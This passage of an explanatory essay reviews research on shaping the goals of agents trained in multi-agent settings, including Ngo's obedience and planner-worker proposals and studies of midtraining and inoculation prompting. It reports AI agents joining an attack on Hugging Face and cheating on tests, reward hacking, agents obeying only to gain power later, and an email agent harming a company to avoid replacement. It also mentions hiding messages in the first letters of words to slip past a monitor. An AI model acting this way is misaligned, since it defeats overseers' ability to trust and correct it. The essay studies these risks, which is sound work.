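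The incident may suggest that multi-agent training produces dangerous goals. OpenAI believes that *subagent training*, in which agents learn to work under another agent's direction, was an important reason the agents deferred to each other. Some of them justified continuing the attack by noting that their peers were doing it. Subagent training is the most direct link between a reward for cooperation and the agents' conduct.

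However, nobody has reported a comparison with the same model trained without the subagent stage, so it is hard to separate the effect of that stage from other possible causes. The agents were trying to pass a test, and a model can learn to cheat on tests without training alongside other agents, as Jose and Stastny's model did. OpenAI had also turned off some monitoring and used models that were less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents that met there may have been unusually likely to join in. Contact with the group may also have influenced them during the test, whatever their earlier training.

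The investigation covered the agents' behaviour during one week, not the causes in their training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants companies to investigate serious incidents more deeply, including what motives drove the agents and how those motives arose from training and deployment.

### Whether an early goal survives later training

Ngo's argument also requires the agents' motives to survive fine-tuning. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes a language model that had learned to answer from a philosophy of impermanence, which was meant to make it less inclined to act in its own interest. Further training on harmless, unrelated examples could erase this behaviour without reducing the model's abilities. If motives learned in a simulation were as easy to erase, Ngo's chief executive might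 lose its desire for resources just by learning the job.

But the behaviour lasted longer if the model had first studied documents about the philosophy, so how a model acquires a trait affects how long it keeps it. Jose and Stastny describe a much more persistent association, between cheating and bad conduct. They trained their model on about 56,000 documents presenting cheating as compatible with good conduct. The model then spoke favourably of cheating, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more widely than models that had never seen the documents. One explanation they offer is that a few hundred million words and word fragments were too few to override what the model had learned from hundreds of billions or more.

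That looks a little like Ngo's prediction, but there is no sign that the model was hiding anything, and it had learned the association from text rather than from competing with other agents. De la Fuente and Conmy's model had also learned by imitating examples. Neither study shows how long a motive acquired through a long rivalry would last.

None of the studies reported here trained agents together for a long time, fine-tuned them for different work, and then tested whether their earlier motives remained. OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment had the first two stages, but Baker and colleagues measured how well the agents learned their new tasks, not whether they still tried to hide or trap each other. Testing for this would require situations where the old motive conflicts with the new task, as in the game with too many keys, and a comparison with agents that had the same fine-tuning but had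 never competed. Ngo expects capable agents to hide their motives, so at least some of the tests would have to be ones the agents did not recognise as tests.

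## Proposals for shaping the goals of agents trained this way

If a short period of fine-tuning is too late to change an agent's motives, designers have to shape those motives earlier. In 2020, Ngo suggested four ways to do this. Designers could reward agents for following human instructions, make them work for a planner who is the only one who knows the task, change the simulated world so that obedience benefits them, or move them to safer kinds of training as they become more capable.

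### Rewarding obedience

Ngo's *Multi-agent safety* outlines a scheme in which people or their avatars give agents instructions inside the simulated world. Agents receive a large reward for obeying and a large penalty for disobeying, on top of whatever they earn for food. The instructions should often oppose what the agents already want, because otherwise an agent could earn the reward for obedience by doing what it was going to do anyway. For example, a forager might be told to leave a full berry bush alone or give its stones to a rival.

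The instructions don't have to resemble real work. Ngo even sees a benefit in using some instructions that we wouldn't want anyone to carry out in the real world, because an agent that follows them is less likely to be acting on some other motive. He hopes that obedience will be unusually easy to learn, since it builds on concepts that agents may already have learned from dealing with each other.

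The conflicts matter because they let an obedient agent earn more than one that only gathers resources. Suppose each training episode contains one instruction, and an agent earns 1 for obeying it and 0 otherwise. In a fraction $q$ of episodes, the instruction conflicts with gathering resources. In the rest, gathering resources is the way to obey. An agent that only gathers then earns $1-q$ on average, while an obedient agent earns 1.

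| Agent | $q=0$ | $q=0.01$ | $q=0.5$ | $q=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gathers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Always avoids resources | 0 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Obeys | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Obeys in order to gain resources later | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With no conflicts, the gatherer and the obedient agent earn the same reward. At $q = 0.01$ their rewards barely differ, and there is a 37% chance that a batch of 100 episodes contains no conflict at all. Constant conflict doesn't work either, because an agent that had only learned to avoid resources would earn full reward. Rare conflicts may still help in practice, as moving the coin in a few levels did in CoinRun.

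The agent in the last row is a bigger problem. It earns 1 whatever the value of $q$, so the reward never separates it from the obedient agent. A commenter on Ngo's post raised this objection, pointing out that learning to obey for the sake of resources takes only one further inference, as it did for the chief executive. Hubinger (2020) has the same worry in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*.

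Ngo agreed that this was a concern, but replied that the instructions could begin much earlier in training than the chief executive's job. Trainers can also choose instructions that oppose particular motives, which is much harder to do in a real job. Starting early should help if the agent's motives are still weak and it cannot yet work out that obedience will benefit it later. However, an agent needs some grasp of what people mean before it can follow their instructions, and by then it may also be able to work out the benefit of obeying.

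Hubinger proposed inspecting the trained agents with transparency tools, which examine what happens inside a neural network. He thought these tools could plausibly catch an agent that had learned a simple substitute for the intended goal, but probably not a deceptive one. He thought designers would probably have to build the checks into training to prevent deception from developing.

Other comments on Ngo's post describe more ways obedience can go wrong. If designers tell agents to jump and reward those that stay off the ground longest, the agents may jump off cliffs or climb trees. Ngo replied to another reader that he meant obedience to the spirit of an instruction, not just its wording. But then a person or another AI system has to judge whether an agent has followed the spirit, because a simple program cannot.

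Agents might also obey because they want to live and know that disobedient agents get deleted. Once out of the simulation, they would have nothing to fear and might stop obeying. This seems more likely if training replaces disobedient agents with copies of obedient ones than if it only adjusts each agent's policy.

Agents could exploit each other's obedience. If they all obey human instructions delivered by a voice in the sky, one of them could climb a tree and shout "bring food". The others would then learn to distrust any instruction that differed from the form they were used to. Designers could mark human instructions with a signal that agents cannot copy, but the agents might learn to obey the signal instead of the people.

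### A planner and a worker

Designers can make agents cooperate by basing each one's reward partly on the others' success. Ngo expects this to be easier than changing the world, but he points out that such agents might still want resources, since resources would help them benefit others as well as themselves. He would prefer agents that care only about fulfilling other agents' goals. His most favoured way to get them is to separate planning from doing:

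1. A planner receives detailed instructions, in ordinary language, for a task too complicated to do alone.
2. A worker cannot see these instructions. It receives only short commands or feedback from the planner.
3. Both receive the same reward.
4. The task changes during the episode, so the worker has to keep listening.
5. Each worker trains with many planners on a very wide range of tasks.

Suppose there are ten equally likely tasks, the task always changes halfway through an episode, and doing the right task throughout earns 1. A worker that ignores the planner and always does the same task earns 0.1 on average. One that follows only the first command earns 0.5, and one that follows every command earns 1.

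With this arrangement, the designers don't have to spot every bad motive themselves, but they need tasks varied enough that, for any goal the worker might acquire, pursuing it is sometimes worse than following the planner. This requirement is hard to meet. A worker that collected tools useful for all ten tasks and then followed the planner could still earn full reward, unless some of the tasks left no time for collecting. A worker that obeyed in order to gain power later would also do as well as one that obeyed sincerely.

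One reader worried that the planner and worker would develop a private code, since nothing in the reward requires them to use English and people can understand only a small fraction of possible languages. The reader suggested having GPT-3 check the messages and penalising any that did not look like English, but noted that a planner could still hide a second message in the first letter of each word. Changing partners would discourage a code that only one pair understood, but all the planners and workers could still settle on a common one.

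Ngo says workers might learn to obey artificial agents but not people. He proposes training them in many different settings, including a small minority with real people, whose time is expensive. He would then test them in unfamiliar worlds with AI systems they had never encountered, and would count cooperation, especially through obedience, as evidence of safety. Melting Pot now offers tests with unfamiliar partners, but it measures the reward agents earn, not whom they obey or why.

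The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face makes this worry more concrete. Subagent training may have taught OpenAI's agents to defer to each other, but it did not make them respect the limits people had set.

### Changing the world instead of the reward

Ngo's suggestions for changing the agents' world come from research on the evolution of altruism. In a model by Fletcher and Doebeli, altruism can evolve when cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose that half the agents in the berry patch always cooperate, half always defect, and each meets its own kind with probability $p$. A cooperator averages $3p$ and a defector averages $p + 5(1-p)$, so cooperators do better when $p$ is above 5/7, or about 71%.

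People can raise this probability by, for example, recognising relatives, telling others who has cheated, and choosing whom to deal with. Ngo speculates that we would have become more altruistic if we had been able to see into each other's brains. He uses such changes to argue that a world's structure can affect the motives that develop in it, though he doesn't think they are reliable enough to make AGI safe. He then suggests three changes that might produce obedience.

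One proposal is specialisation. Ngo suggests restricting what workers can see and do, so that they earn more reward by obeying a planner than by overriding it. For example, a worker that sees little of the world might make the right choice half the time by itself, while its planner is right 90% of the time, so the worker earns more by obeying. If the worker could see everything and was right 95% of the time, it would earn more by overriding the planner. However, an AI that had learned to obey because its planner usually knew better might stop obeying once it knew more than people did.

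Designers could also make it easier for agents to learn from each other, for example by letting them read and write a permanent record. An agent that gets most of its knowledge from others has more reason to listen to them and less reason to make every decision alone. But it can learn a great deal from others without obeying them, as people do when they read in a library.

Finally, designers could set tasks that need large-scale coordination. An agent acting alone achieves little on these, so agents may learn to follow a central planner and to punish those who don't. But some may obey only to avoid punishment, and these agents would have no reason to obey people who could not punish them.

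Hubinger warns that even if designers managed to reproduce the conditions that made people cooperative, the agents might cooperate with each other and not with us. He compares this to how people might treat aliens very different from themselves. Ngo's answer is again to train agents in varied settings, sometimes with people, and to test them thoroughly.

### Moving from competitive worlds to safer training

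Competition may be needed only early in the development of intelligence. Ngo ranks four kinds of training from most dangerous to safest: competing with other agents, doing general tasks in a large simulation, doing limited tasks such as games, and answering questions. He thinks the safer kinds are harder ways to build AGI from scratch. An agent would therefore start in a competitive world and move to the next safer kind of training whenever it reached a certain level of ability.

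This works only if safer training is hard mainly at the beginning. Ngo offers tentative reasons to think so. An intelligent agent explores better, so it can learn from rarer rewards, and designers can make questions or games almost as hard as they like. An agent that has acted in a world may also understand language better because it knows what the words refer to. Ngo cites Helen Keller, who became deaf and blind before age two and later wrote 12 books, and suggests that evolution had already prepared her brain to learn from very limited information.

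The agent also has to lose the dangerous motives it learned from competing. This is hard to reconcile with Ngo's argument about the chief executive, because motives that survive a move to office work might also survive a move to answering questions. The safer stages would last longer than fine-tuning, which should help, but Ngo is very uncertain that it would be enough. He suggests developers could identify the parts of the network responsible for pursuing goals and remove them before the next stage. This would work only if goals were reasonably separate from knowledge inside the network.

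In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which is known to make models misbehave in unrelated conversations. After further training on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation, the models passed the usual tests but still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the coding examples. An agent moved from a simulated rivalry to answering questions might likewise seem safe until it met a situation resembling the rivalry. The comparison is loose because these models learned by imitating examples, not by competing.

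Another objection is that answering questions may not be very safe. One reader pointed out that a system able to write the best advertising slogan for a product would need a model of human psychology and might need to plan for long-term profit. Developers have also mostly trained models in the opposite order, starting with text and adding reinforcement learning later, as Ngo noticed at the time. Now that training on text gives models so much general ability, there is less reason to begin with a dangerous competition.

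### Early training on aligned conduct

None of the studies described here tests any of Ngo's four proposals as he set it out. They offer at most indirect evidence about the planner and worker, the changes to the world, and the move from competition to safer training. Research on language models comes closer to testing the obedience reward, because it has tested the related ideas of influencing a model's conduct early in training and instructing it to do things its developers don't really want.

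*Midtraining* is a stage between a model's general training on text and its final training as an assistant. In alignment midtraining, developers use this stage to teach the model how a well-behaved AI acts. The idea builds on *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), in which Tice, Radmard and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, about 1% of the text was invented articles and stories about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The table shows how often the models, before their final training, chose the worse of two actions in questions about such situations.

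| Text used in training | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The benefit remained after later training as an assistant. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the documents only in the last tenth of the text training gave most of the benefit.

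OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) was much less encouraging. The researchers trained one copy of a model the size of o4-mini, a commercial reasoning model, on 230,000 of the documents about well-behaved AIs, and a second copy on documents about misbehaving AIs. A third copy received neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on subjects such as maths and programming, with no safety training.

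On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, but differed less than in the original study. In more realistic conversations, the two models that had read about AI mostly behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. On tests where the models acted as agents, their average scores did not differ significantly. Reading about misbehaving AIs sometimes improved behavior. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model.

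Like Ngo's proposal, these experiments intervene before most of the training that teaches an agent to do tasks. But the models in the experiments read about good conduct, whereas Ngo's agents would be rewarded for obeying, often when that conflicts with their existing motives. The OpenAI result therefore weakens the case for relying on early training alone, but it doesn't show that his proposal would fail.

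A later study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), had more success by training models first on documents explaining how they should behave and why, and then on example conversations. In the test, a model working as a company's email agent learned that it might be replaced and had the chance to prevent this by doing something harmful. The full method reduced harmful behaviour from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations that included reasoning, without the documents, reduced it only to 48% and 14%.

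The documents specifically discussed self-preservation, so this test was close to what they taught, and no long reinforcement learning followed. De la Fuente and Conmy also found that harmless later training could erase the conduct tested here. They preserved both the conduct and the model's abilities by mixing the model's own answers to ordinary requests into the conversation stage from the start. When they added these answers afterwards, the good conduct faded. This suggests that Ngo's designers should keep giving instructions throughout training, not just early on.

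Rewarding good conduct directly is closer still to Ngo's proposal. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded models for showing beneficial traits in realistic scenarios. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in subjects outside the training, and say the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. But those scenarios had a clear standard of good conduct, which Ngo thought a simulated contest would lack.

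### Asking for misconduct during training

Inoculation prompting takes an almost opposite approach. Developers add an instruction requesting the bad behaviour to the training examples, then leave it out when people use the model. Two teams introduced the method in October 2025. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Spanish answers written in capital letters. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed.

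They explain that the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour. The method also worked against misconduct. Telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant almost eliminated the broader misbehaviour caused by training on three narrow sets of examples, including insecure code.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a small model entirely on programming answers that cheated by working only for the visible test. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model solved more problems properly than before training. In four of five cases, instructions that drew out more bad behaviour before training also tended to prevent more of it after training, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

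Inoculation resembles Ngo's unusual instructions in that a model does something undesirable because it was told to, which gives it less reason to become an agent that does such things unprompted. But Ngo wanted to reward obedience until it overrode every other motive, whereas inoculation tries to stop one unwanted behaviour from spreading. Designers of a simulated contest could similarly tell agents that deception is allowed in this game.

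Both teams used imitation and left reinforcement learning for later work. Dubiński and colleagues report that Anthropic has since used the method in reinforcement learning for its production models. Jose and Stastny's experiment with cheating gives some support for using it in reinforcement learning.

Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the training instruction could also bring the misconduct back, even if they had the opposite meaning. This was less common, but still happened, when the model had trained on its own answers or on examples with written reasoning. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests a possible remedy, training the model to give its normal answers even when the original instruction appears again.

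*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) combines the two approaches by moving inoculation into midtraining. After the models trained on risky advice, one version of this method reduced misconduct from 49% to 21% on similar questions and from 41% to 17% on different ones. Ordinary inoculation prompting did better on the similar questions and about equally well on the others.

Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers have to know what behaviour to ask for. This would be a serious limitation in a long simulated contest. For example, OpenAI's researchers did not expect the hiders to trap the seekers, so they would not have thought to inoculate the hiders against doing so.
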